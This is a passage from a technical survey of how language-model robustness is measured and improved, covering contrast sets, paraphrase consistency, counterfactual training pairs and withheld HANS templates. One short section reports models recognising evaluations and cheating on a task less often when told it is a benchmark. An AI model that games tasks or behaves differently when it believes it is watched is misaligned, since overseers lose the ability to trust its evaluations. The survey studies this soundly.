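The edited items might be harder than the originals. To check, Gardner and colleagues answered items from four datasets themselves, and nobody answered items they had written. Their accuracy on film reviews hardly changed, from 94.3% on the original items to 93.9% on the edited ones. On Quoref, which asks what names and pronouns refer to, their accuracy fell from 95.2% to 88.4%. The model's score on Quoref fell from 70.5 to 55.4, and some of the model's drop may come from harder questions.

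The parsing result shows why consistency is worth reporting alongside accuracy. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark. On 150 pairs of original and edited sentences, its published percentages correspond to 97 originals right, 69 edited versions right, and 26 pairs with both right. It therefore got exactly one version right in 114 pairs, about three quarters of the total. With only two plausible attachments, we would expect this result from a parser that uses "demanded talks with" and ignores the rest of the phrase.

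Consistency also depends on the size of the sets. A model with 90% accuracy and independent errors would answer every item correctly in 81% of pairs but only 59% of sets of five. A developer can compare two models on the same contrast sets, but a difference in scores between datasets may only reflect the size of their sets.

Failing a contrast set shows that the model's answers around an item don't follow the task, but passing doesn't show that they do, because nobody can write every possible nearby item. Gardner and colleagues kept contrast examples out of the training data because the model could learn new simple rules from them. Counterexample training includes such examples, so it carries that risk. If the same people write the training pairs and the contrast sets, following the same instructions, a high consistency score could mean only that the model has learned their editing habits.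 Consistent answers on new edits by different people would be stronger evidence of judgment.

### New wordings, templates and datasets

A developer can instead train on some wordings and test on others. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) gives an example from model editing, which changes a single fact in a trained model. The edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. It uses the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", and the test uses held-out phrasings such as "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language". If the edited model completes these with "English", it has learned more than a new answer to one string of words.

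However, a model that gives "English" for everybody's native language would also pass, so the test includes prompts about other people, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is", where the answer should still be French. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) calls these distractor prompts and uses them to check that an edit stays local. Counterexample data need the same control. If new phrasings of "The actor was paid by the judge" appear only with hypotheses that don't follow, a model that learned to reject short passive sentences will pass.

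Withholding a whole template from training is a harder test, because the model can't rely on having seen the sentence pattern. A developer can leave out one passive template and train on the others, or leave out all passives and train only on sentences with relative clauses. The second design is harder still, since the model has to apply what it learned from one grammatical construction to another. HANS makes both designs possible because each of its examples comes from a known template.

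The number of templates matters more than the number of examples. Five withheld templates can generate 5,000 test items, but if a model's answer depends on the sentence pattern, its answers within each template will nearly all match. The developer then has closer to five observations than 5,000. Reporting accuracy for each template, and separately for entailed and non-entailed items, helps reveal this pattern. A model could average 80% by getting most items right in every template, or by getting every item right in four templates and none in the fifth.

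Withheld templates may still share vocabulary, length and an unnatural neatness with the training data, especially if the same person wrote both. Testing on another dataset removes more of these similarities. A model that does well there can't be relying only on quirks of its original training set.

But datasets can share quirks. In both SNLI and MNLI, for example, crowdworkers tended to write contradictions with a negation. Gardner and colleagues point out that collecting more data in the same way will reproduce the same biases. Transfer is better evidence when the second dataset has a different origin, such as questions that people asked for their own purposes. But a failure to transfer is then harder to interpret. A model that judges meaning quite well could still lose points because the new data may use unfamiliar vocabulary or draw the line between "neutral" and "contradiction" elsewhere.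 Testing a model trained without the counterexamples on the same new data helps to separate these difficulties from the effect of the counterexamples.

### Agreement across paraphrases

Paraphrase tests keep the meaning and change the wording. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, define a score called paraphrase consistency. The tester writes k paraphrases of a prompt x, and the model answers each one, always choosing its most probable next word so that random sampling can't cause disagreement. If aᵢ is the answer to paraphrase i, then

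$$PC@k(x) = \frac{\max_a \left|\{i : a_i = a\}\right|}{k}$$

PC@10 is the share of ten paraphrases that receive the most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If we ask for the capital of Australia in ten different ways, a model that answers "Sydney" every time has a PC@10 of 10/10 = 1.0 and an accuracy of zero. It scores higher on PC@10 than a model that answers "Canberra" six times and gives four different wrong answers, which has a PC@10 of 0.6 and an accuracy of 60%.

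Flouro and Chadwick found a real case while compressing a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. When they asked for the largest planet, the original model gave answers including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and scored 0.20. The compressed model scored 0.60, answering six times that the largest planet is the sun.

Low scores are also easy to misread. The score can't be zero, because at least one answer is always the most common. On yes/no questions, a model that answered by tossing a coin would average about 0.62 over ten paraphrases, so 0.65 would be close to chance. If the tester compares answers as strings, "5" and "five" count as disagreement. Agreement under one kind of change may not extend to others. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) warns that models can be very consistent on one kind of test and unstable on another.

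Requiring answers to be correct as well as consistent solves the Sydney problem. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a question under "robust accuracy" only if the model answers all of its paraphrases correctly. They also report how often a model that got the original question right gets a paraphrase wrong. They trained a separate model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning but are likely to cause errors. On a set of simple factual questions, GPT-5 got 9.9% of single paraphrases wrong. With five paraphrases per question, it got at least one wrong for 26.0% of the questions.

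Such worst-case figures also include errors made by the test itself. Yu and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and it rejected about one in eight of their generator's paraphrases on one dataset. A bad paraphrase that the judge misses can look like a failure of the tested model. If that happened at random for 5% of paraphrases, even a perfectly consistent model would fail at least once in five tries on about 23% of questions. This problem affects the 9.9% figure much less.

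High robust accuracy shows that a model doesn't depend on one particular wording, but the model could still rely on a cue that every paraphrase preserves, such as a name that always goes with the same answer. Contrast sets are better at finding such cues because their edits change the answer while keeping much of the wording.

### When one generator writes both sets

A language model that generates counterexamples tends to repeat certain edits, just as crowdworkers do. For example, it might usually make a statement false by adding "fails to". A model trained on these edits can learn that phrase as a cue, and using the cue will raise its score on a new test from the same generator. Keeping the training and test items separate doesn't help, because both sets contain the cue.

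Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with images in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. They trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using datasets in which the direction of the X-ray beam predicted the diagnosis more and more strongly. An image generator then changed the apparent direction while trying to preserve the patient's anatomy. A classifier that ignores direction should give both versions the same diagnosis. As the shortcut grew stronger in the training data, the share of diagnoses that changed rose from 11% to 47%. Ordinary changes, such as flipping the image or altering its colours, didn't produce this rise. On real images from similarly biased data, the chance that a classifier ranked a scan with fluid above one without stayed between 72% and 84%.

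Adding edited scans to the training data seemed to fix the problem, lowering the share of diagnoses that changed at the strongest bias from 59.3% to 11.5%. Xing and colleagues used one generator for the training images and another for the audit, because a classifier could otherwise look robust just by fitting one generator's edits.

This is a sensible precaution, but both generators are variants of the same method and may leave similar patterns in their images. Performance on real images rose only from 0.703 to 0.712, so most of the evidence for the repair comes from generated images. Real scans with no link between direction and diagnosis would be a more independent check, although hospitals may not have such a set.

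Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on paraphrases from their own generator, then tested it on paraphrases from that generator and three other models. Its robust accuracy on simple factual questions rose from 6.1% to 16.9% with their own generator's paraphrases and from 5.7% to 18.3% with DeepSeek-V3's. It also rose with the other two models' paraphrases. Habits peculiar to the training generator are therefore unlikely to explain the gains. However, DeepSeek-V3 was not completely independent of the training data, because it had also judged the training paraphrases.

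For text, a developer can check directly for patterns left by the generator, using a hypothesis-only baseline, which sees the hypothesis but not the premise. This baseline should do poorly at predicting the labels of the edited sentences. If it does well on both the training and test edits, the two sets probably share a cue. Human-written items are then a better test, provided that their writers haven't seen the generated ones.

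### Constant answers and recognised tests

It is often easier to think of an edit that makes a true statement false than one that makes a false statement true. An NLVR2 example in the paper by Gardner and colleagues starts with a true sentence about two chow dogs, "similarly-colored and similarly-posed", facing each other in one image. Changing the dogs to cats, "two" to "three", or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored" makes the sentence false. A model that always outputs "false" gets all three edited sentences right and only the original wrong.

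Consistency handles this case because it includes the original item, but a challenge set made only of edited items may not. The non-entailed half of HANS rewards a model for always saying no, and a sycophancy test in which every user's addition is wrong rewards a model for always disagreeing. This is easy to fix by including items of the same form with the opposite answer and reporting accuracy for each answer separately. If a model gets 98% of the false statements right and 40% of the true ones, its 69% average doesn't show its strong preference for answering "false".

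The model may also recognise the test, which is a harder problem to fix. Anthropic audited its Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge model linked a specific choice Mythos made to signs that it was treating the situation as a test. Contrast sets are easy to recognise as tests because their sentences are nearly identical and mention occupations that rarely come up in ordinary conversation. A model might work through such items carefully and still fall back on a cue when a user asks something similar in passing.

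A model's ability to recognize a test only spoils the test if it changes the model's answers. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured this effect for cheating, which is a different behaviour from relying on surface cues. The task offered a tempting illegitimate way to succeed. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single prompt change on an obviously artificial task.

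Cheema uses "evaluation invariance" to mean behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model believes it is being tested. A developer can look for it by placing the same true and false statements in a bare list and in ordinary requests, such as a draft email the user wants checked. If the cue effect is near zero in the list but returns in the emails, the list results overstate what the training achieved.

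## Counterfactual pairs compared with ordinary data of the same size

Counterfactual pairs make a training set larger, and more data of almost any kind tends to improve a model. Researchers therefore have to compare the pairs with an equal number of ordinary examples to isolate their effect. On film reviews, models trained on the pairs usually do better, even when the test reviews come from a different source than the training reviews. On natural language inference, most studies find a gain of a point or two at best, and some find a loss. The pairs also make inference models rely more on negation words as a sign of contradiction.

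### How people wrote the first pairs

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) introduced the pairs that most later studies use. For the sentiment task, workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rewrote film reviews so that the opposite label applied, keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One review mentioned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave three stars out of ten. The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating to eight.

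For the inference pairs, workers rewrote each SNLI hypothesis twice, once for each of the two other labels, and left the premise unchanged. In a separate task, workers rewrote the premise twice and left the hypothesis unchanged. Three other workers checked each new pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. That left about 1,670 seed examples and 6,660 edited ones for training, roughly 8,300 in all. Workers spent about four minutes on each edited sentence and about five on each edited review, and earned $0.65 for either.

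The sentiment results were good. Here are the scores for BERT, with the same number of training reviews in each row:

| Training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 ordinary reviews | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| 1,700 ordinary, 1,700 edited | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

The last three columns matter most, because nobody edited those texts. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier on the three outside datasets, and training on the pairs gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The edited reviews do have recognisable features, since BERT could tell them from the originals 77.3% of the time, when chance is 50%. But recognising those workers' edits can't explain the gains on ordinary Amazon and Yelp reviews, which don't contain them.

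The gains may come from the model no longer relying on film-genre cues, which don't help with reviews of other products such as kitchen appliances. A simpler classifier that weighs only individual words, trained on the original reviews alone, treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Workers had no reason to change a film's genre when they changed the verdict, so both words appeared about equally often with each label in the combined data, and the classifier stopped relying on them.

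For inference, the researchers tested BERT on SNLI and on the two kinds of edited item:

| Training data | SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 seed examples | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 examples, mostly edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300 ordinary examples | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 ordinary examples | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The pairs helped most on edited premises, where the same hypothesis appears with different labels, so a model that uses only the hypothesis must fail. BERT trained on 60 times as much ordinary data still scored ten points lower on these examples than BERT trained on the pairs. A classifier given only hypotheses scored 44.0% on SNLI after training on the mixed set and 60.2% after training on ordinary data, so the edits had removed many of the cues in the hypotheses.

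This is evidence that BERT made more use of the premise. But the same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits under the same instructions, and the inference experiments, unlike the sentiment experiments, included no outside dataset. The inference result was therefore weaker than the sentiment result from the start.

### Inference on an outside dataset

Huang and colleagues ran the missing comparison with ordinary data of the same size. They trained RoBERTa-base on 8,300 examples that included counterfactual edits, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, or on the seed examples alone, and tested it on MNLI. Training on so few examples gives unstable results, so they repeated each condition 20 times with different settings and random seeds. They also drew five samples of ordinary data.

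RoBERTa did better with counterfactual edits added to the seed examples than with the seeds alone, but no better than with the same amount of ordinary data. A developer who compared only the seeds with and without the edits would have credited the edits with a gain that additional ordinary examples would also have brought.

Huang and colleagues suggest that variety explains the gain. They counted how many distinct sequences of four words each training set contains:

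| Training set | Distinct words | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 seeds | 3,500 | 21,500 |
| 8,300 with edits | 4,800 | 42,500 |
| 8,300 ordinary | 6,200 | 60,200 |

A minimal edit repeats most of its original, so it adds less new language than a new example does. The edited set contains five versions of each seed item, while the ordinary set contains 8,300 separately written hypotheses. The model would have to learn something extra from the pairs to make up for the reduced variety, and the two sets gave roughly equal results on MNLI.

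Later comparisons differ in the details. Joshi and He found that the pairs barely changed BERT's accuracy on MNLI (60.2%, compared with 59.7% for ordinary data) but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a small gain for BERT, which scored 58.5% and 60.8% on the two halves of MNLI with the pairs, compared with 57.4% and 59.4% without them. Its accuracy on SNLI itself fell by about five points.

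*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result for the pairs, which beat ordinary data of the same size on MNLI for both BERT and RoBERTa, though not for an older kind of network without pretraining. These studies all used the 2019 edits, so their results must differ because of the choice of ordinary examples, the training settings or chance. An effect that changes direction for such reasons is probably small. For RoBERTa, I would give the null result the most weight because it is based on the most runs.

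As Joshi and He enlarged both training sets, they found that the pairs were better on MNLI only below about 2,000 examples. After that, the benefit of further pairs levelled off while ordinary data kept helping. They think the workers kept making the same kinds of edit, so more pairs added little new information. They also suggest that RoBERTa gains less from the pairs than BERT does because its broader pretraining lets it learn from the rare but useful examples in ordinary data. Two models are not enough to establish this explanation, but if it is right, the pairs would help less as models improve.

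### Are edits cheaper?

Pairs could still be worth buying if they cost less than new examples. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) made this argument in *More Bang for Your Buck*, using BoolQ's yes/no questions. Workers changed up to four words in a question to try to reverse its answer, and other workers checked the results. This turned about 4,000 original questions into 17,000.

Suppose a new question costs one unit and an edited one costs r units. If each group contains one new question and c − 1 edits of it, then C groups cost

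$$b = \bigl(1 + (c-1)\,r\bigr)\,C$$

A budget of 1,500 units buys 1,500 new questions. If a developer instead writes groups of four, each with one new question and three edits, the same budget buys 375 groups, or 1,500 questions, when an edit costs as much as a new question (r = 1). It buys about 2,140 questions at r = 0.6 and 3,000 at r = 1/3.

Khashabi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on 339 BoolQ questions that experts had edited for a contrast set, and on 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset. Neither test set came from their own workers. At r = 1/3, training on the groups of edited questions raised accuracy by about 10% on the contrast set and 5% on MultiRC. The gains were slightly smaller at r = 0.6.

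These comparisons hold the budget fixed, so the model with edits also sees more questions. When Khashabi and colleagues held the number of questions at 3,700, the size of the groups made no difference on two of the three test sets. On those tests, an edited question therefore helped about as much as a new one. Edits are still useful to a developer who can't get more original questions, for example in a language with few speakers online.

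The price advantage is less certain. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 for an edited question, but they didn't know what BoolQ's original questions had cost and used $0.60 as a typical price. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020) compared five ways of collecting inference data, two of which gave workers an existing sentence to start from. Workers took three to four minutes per prompt with all five. If that is typical, r is close to 1 for inference, and editing saves little money. Huang and colleagues also saw no obvious value in paying crowdworkers to write such edits for training.

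### Learning one kind of edit

The linear model predicted that edits to some relevant features would make a model neglect the others. Joshi and He tested this on real text by sorting the edits into types. A word swap changes "swimming" to "running", an insertion adds a word such as "tall", and a phrase swap changes "saw" to "had just met". They trained RoBERTa on 700 seed examples and 700 edits of a single type, or on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples, and tested it on every type:

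| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Quantifiers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

A model trained on insertions gained about four points on new insertions and lost about 14 on negation edits. If it had learned to judge inference, it should have improved on both, or at least not become worse at one. A model trained on word swaps similarly improved on word swaps and got worse on everything else. Phrase swaps transferred best, probably because the category is broad enough to include many of the other changes. The training and test edits came from the same 2019 collection, so the benefit didn't transfer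 from one type of edit to another even when the authors and instructions were the same.

Yes/no questions gave a more favourable result. Joshi and He replaced 683 of 9,427 ordinary BoolQ questions with edited data of one type. Word swaps improved accuracy on all five types they tested, including quantifiers, where it rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. Negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered it by two or three points on word swaps and phrase swaps. These losses were smaller, possibly because over nine tenths of the training data were still ordinary questions, which kept the other features useful. However, adding more edited questions lowered the model's score on MultiRC.

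More varied edits help, as the theory would predict. Joshi and He kept the inference training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, starting with insertions. Accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types, and with all six it passed that of ordinary data. This is consistent with the results for the full set, because 1,400 examples is within the range where pairs beat ordinary data.

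Fan and colleagues examined the sentences a model gets wrong after training on sentiment pairs. Many have a structure that reverses or qualifies the obvious words, such as a film review that opens "it's predictable, but" and goes on to praise the film's style and depth. RoBERTa trained on original reviews gave this review a 99% chance of being positive. After training on pairs, it rated the review slightly more likely to be negative. Workers reverse reviews mostly by replacing adjectives and seldom rebuild a sentence, so the pairs taught the model to attend to "predictable" and neglect "but". The researchers picked this example and four others, but it fits their wider finding that errors after training on pairs tended to involve complex sentences.

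Qiu and colleagues show that the usual loss function for training classifiers shifts weight from unedited features to edited ones, just as least squares does in the linear model. To counter this, they add a contrastive loss, a penalty that pulls together the internal representations of examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. Each example is then compared not only with its own edited copy but also with unrelated examples, which differ from it in more than the edited words. This raised BERT's accuracy to 60.5% and 62.3% on the two halves of MNLI, about three points above ordinary training on ordinary data. Fan and colleagues used different penalties for the same purpose and also improved on plain training with pairs. Some of the disappointing results may therefore come from how the models were trained on the pairs, though even with these gains the models remain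 far from a general ability to judge inference.

### How the pairs strengthened the negation cue

Huang and colleagues found one test on which training with the edits clearly hurt performance. The test adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in a set of MNLI examples, which puts "not" in each hypothesis without changing whether it follows from the premise. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on the seeds plus 6,660 correctly labelled edits than after training on ordinary data or on the seeds alone.

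Joshi and He traced the problem to the workers' habits. They counted the labels of all hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't". In the seed data, most of these hypotheses were contradictions, and adding the edits raised the share further. "No" was among the ten words workers inserted most often when they turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, but not when they turned one into a neutral hypothesis. Workers also removed negations to undo contradictions, as when "The man has no glasses" became "The man wears glasses". Both kinds of edit leave "no" concentrated in contradictions.

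The premise edits can't have caused this. When a worker rewrites only the premise, a hypothesis such as "The man has no glasses" appears once with each of the three labels. Across the seeds and premise edits together, every hypothesis word therefore appears equally often with each label, so any remaining link between "no" and contradiction must come from the edited hypotheses. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* offers some support, since one of its methods had workers edit a premise, which largely removed the link between negation and contradiction found in MNLI and added no strong new cue.

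The edits could weaken the hypothesis cues overall and still strengthen one of them, negation, because most hypotheses contain no negation. A classifier that sees only hypotheses can lose much of its accuracy even if the labels of the few hypotheses with "no" or "not" become easier to guess.

Joshi and He measured the drop in accuracy on two test sets. On the test with the added phrase, accuracy was 49.6% after training on pairs and 57.5% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The added phrase is strange enough that it might cause errors for other reasons, so they also collected natural MNLI examples with a negation in the hypothesis and a label other than contradiction. On these examples, accuracy was 55.7% after training on pairs and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. Qiu and colleagues later found a similar gap for BERT on the added phrase (35.4% and 41.0%), and their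 contrastive loss closed most of it, raising accuracy to 39.2%.

Word overlap followed the same pattern. Among examples where the premise contained over 90% of the hypothesis's words, the share labelled entailment was higher with the edits than without them. With either kind of training, the models scored below 10% on the non-entailed half of HANS. The workers weren't told to write examples against the overlap shortcut, so it isn't surprising that their edits didn't remove it. Huang and colleagues suggest that experts could direct workers to target particular shortcuts, which is closer to what a developer who knew of a problem would do.

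### Pairs written by language models

Language models have made edits far cheaper to produce, which makes the cost argument relevant again. Because a model can learn patterns specific to one generator, studies of these pairs are most useful when they include both a test set from another source and a control trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

An early study had both. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in two versions trained on positive or negative film reviews. To reverse a negative sentence, their method picks out its topics, such as "film" and "source material", and has the positive version write a new sentence that must include them. The results are looser than minimal edits. They then trained RoBERTa-base on 8,173 sentences, either all ordinary or including 2,203 counterfactuals, and averaged 30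 runs:

| Counterfactuals in training | IMDb | Crowdworkers' edits | Contrast sets | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 92.1% | 86.9% | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Automatic antonym swaps | 92.7% | 94.2% | 89.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| GPT-2 | 92.9% | 94.8% | 90.0% | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Crowdworkers | 93.1% | 96.1% | 92.8% | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

People wrote all the edited test items, so the gains don't depend on patterns in GPT-2's text. The gains are around three points on edited film reviews and between zero and 1.5 points on reviews from other sources. The crowdworkers' pairs did best on crowdworkers' edits, as we would expect, since the same process produced both sets.

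Only about half of the 50 GPT-2 sentences the researchers checked had changed the sentiment, so many of the training labels were wrong or doubtful. This makes the gains harder to explain. Even so, the link to an original sentence seems to matter. Howard and colleagues also trained on sentences generated without the required topics, which had the opposite sentiment but little to do with the originals. Accuracy fell on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews. Adding more pairs kept raising accuracy on the contrast sets, but accuracy on Amazon reviews levelled off.

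Newer generators write much better sentences, but the comparisons are often weaker. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model*, start with a RoBERTa-large classifier trained on inference data. They find the three phrases in a premise that receive the most attention from its last layer, meaning the most weight in its calculation, and hide them one at a time. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 or 14 billion parameters fills each gap so as to produce a new label. A score then measures how far the edit moves the classifier towards that label:

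$$\delta = p(\text{new label} \mid \text{edited premise}) - p(\text{new label} \mid \text{original premise})$$

The method trains Qwen to prefer high-scoring edits to low-scoring ones. It then generates a new batch and keeps only edits with δ above 0.7.

On a difficult part of SNLI, the larger generator raised the classifier's F1 score (an average that balances missed cases against false alarms) from 58.3 to 64.9. Adding the crowdworkers' 2019 edits gave 61.3. On MNLI, the F1 score rose from about 87 to 89. The test items were original rather than generated, but they came from the same datasets as the training data. The method's consistency score of 87%, however, depends on edits that the same generating process made from test items.

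Zhang and colleagues don't report a comparison with a classifier trained on the same amount of ordinary data. For the difficult part of SNLI, their method added 16,403 edits to 20,000 ordinary examples, which gave the improved classifier over 80% more training data. Competing methods added between 9,218 and 14,208 edits, and the methods that added more generally scored higher. Some or all of the improvement could therefore come from the amount of data.

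Another problem is that the filter removes edits on which the classifier's shortcut gives the wrong answer. A probability can't be negative, so δ can exceed 0.7 only if the classifier already gives the edited example more than a 70% chance of having the new label. The classifier therefore already gets the remaining examples right. Training on them may still make it more confident or expose it to more varied wording, but they are not counterexamples to its mistakes.

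*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) targets known cues. The pipeline first ranks word pairs in SNLI by how strongly they predict a label. "Nobody is", for example, appears 1,784 times with contradiction and never with another label. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the premise, but not the hypothesis, to change the label, so the word pair occurs equally often with two opposing labels. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it changed a premise about two boys on a trampoline to put them indoors. Two language models had to approve every edit.

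He used these pairs to further train ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT already trained on SNLI. Training on the pairs alone lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing the pairs half and half with ordinary examples, newly sampled on each pass, kept it at 88.4%. With both methods, consistency (the share of pairs in which the model got both versions right) rose from 63.5% to 81.0%.

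Before the extra training, the model got exactly one version right in about 36% of the test pairs and both wrong in well under 1%. Afterwards, it got exactly one right in about 19%. A model that looks only at the hypothesis couldn't have eliminated about half of the failures.

However, the same pipeline made all 468 edited test items, and Román Jaimes did not test on HANS, MNLI or human-written edits. The edits also introduce at least one new cue. GPT-5-mini turned entailment into contradiction, contradiction into entailment, and neutral examples into one or the other. No edited example is neutral, so a model that recognises GPT-5-mini's edits can rule out that label. Word overlap may be another cue. To make "A tall human standing" follow from a premise about a man, GPT-5-mini added "tall" to the premise. If it often copies words from the hypothesis to produce entailment, a model trained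 on its edits could learn the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests for.

The study also lacks a size-matched control. Both of its training methods used the generated pairs, so it can't show how much another round of training on ordinary data would have helped. Another round probably wouldn't have raised consistency by 17.5 points, since the model had already been trained on all of SNLI. The more serious doubt is whether the gain would hold on edits from another source.

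Zhang and Pavlick included an outside test and size-matched controls, but they studied ordinary synthetic examples rather than counterfactual pairs. They trained a Llama-2-7B generator on MNLI and used it to write 1.8 million new examples. They then took classifiers trained on between zero and 392,000 MNLI examples, trained them further on 18,000 to 73,000 synthetic or original examples, and tested them on HANS.

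Zhang and Pavlick expected the synthetic data to improve MNLI scores and worsen HANS scores, but they clearly found this in only one case, a classifier that had started with 20,000 examples. In most settings, the same amount of original data helped HANS scores more, or hurt them less, than the synthetic data did. Full word overlap was about twice as common in the synthetic examples as in the originals, but 92% of those overlap cases were entailed, only slightly more than the 90% in the original data. So text from a language model doesn't necessarily make a shortcut much worse, but it doesn't weaken one either unless someone designs it to.

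Some 2026 studies use better tests but still don't compare counterfactual pairs with the same amount of ordinary data. *iFlip* (2026) and *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) both train on generated pairs and test on counterfactuals annotated by people, which reduces the risk of rewarding a model for learning the generator's habits. The baseline in *iFlip* is trained on the original data alone, so the model trained with pairs sees twice as many examples. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) also compares its pairs with the original data alone. The task is judging the sentiment towards one aspect of a product or service, such as the food at a restaurant. The pairs raised accuracy from 62.8% to 74.6% on counterfactual test items, but only from 87.2% to 88.4% on ordinary items.

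Models that detect fallacies often flag sound arguments because of their wording. *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) tries to reduce this error by adding 703 pairs of arguments to the training data of DeBERTa-v3-large, another relative of BERT. A language model wrote the pairs, each made up of a valid and a fallacious argument that differ as little as possible. F1 on the original kind of test data rose by only 0.4%. On 300 examples from Reddit, the share of sound arguments that the model flagged fell from 64% to 26.7%.

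The Reddit examples didn't come from the generator, so recognising generated text can't explain this improvement. The model also reached an F1 score of 85.9% on those examples, which it couldn't have done by flagging nothing. But half of the added arguments are valid, and a model that flags too many arguments might improve after seeing 703 more valid ones of any kind. Training it on 703 unrelated valid arguments and 703 unrelated fallacies would show whether the pairing caused the improvement.

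## Experiments that withhold templates from training

When researchers trained BERT on some HANS templates and tested it on others, it did well on some withheld templates and failed others completely. As it improved on the counterexamples, it also got worse on similar sentences where the old shortcut gives the right answer.

### Leaving out parts of HANS

McCoy and colleagues first added 30,000 new examples to MNLI's training data, using all thirty HANS templates. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI hardly changed (84.1% before, 84.4% after). Two of the other three models also did well. The remaining model, which ignores word order and so can't distinguish "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge paid the actor", scored 26% on the non-entailed overlap cases.

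McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments to check whether the models had only memorised the templates. Each experiment withheld six templates from training and tested the models on those six, so that every template was withheld once across the five experiments.

For six constructions, the same experiment withheld both the entailed and the non-entailed template. These are the fairest tests, because the added examples don't show the model either answer for that construction. The table gives BERT's accuracy before and after the extra training:

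| Withheld construction | Non-entailed, before → after | Entailed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw …") | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clause ("The actors that danced saw …") | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Opening adverb ("Probably …" / "Certainly …") | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Clause after a verb ("said that …" / "remembered that …") | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
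| Main clause following "unless …" / "although …" | 0% → 17% | 100% → 97% |
| Clause after "unless" / "because" | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |

The first three rows are real successes. BERT learned to reject "The artists saw the authors" after "Probably the artists saw the authors", while still accepting the same kind of inference after "Certainly". McCoy and colleagues suggest that training on the other templates made BERT less likely to accept every clause in the premise, so it relied on what it had already learned about the adverbs.

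In the last row, BERT scored 100% on "unless" but also rejected 97% of the valid inferences from "because". It had learned to answer "not entailed" for nearly every clause of this type, so its score on "unless" is not evidence of transfer.

BERT did even worse on passives. One experiment trained it on entailed passives and withheld the non-entailed ones, and another did the reverse. BERT scored 0% on the withheld passives both times. The first result is unsurprising because BERT already accepted every passive inference before the extra training. In the second experiment, accuracy on valid inferences such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" fell from 100% to 0%. McCoy and colleagues think BERT had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. Accuracy also fell, from 39% to 8%, on invalid conjunction inferences such as "The doctors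 saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" after training that included only the entailed kind.

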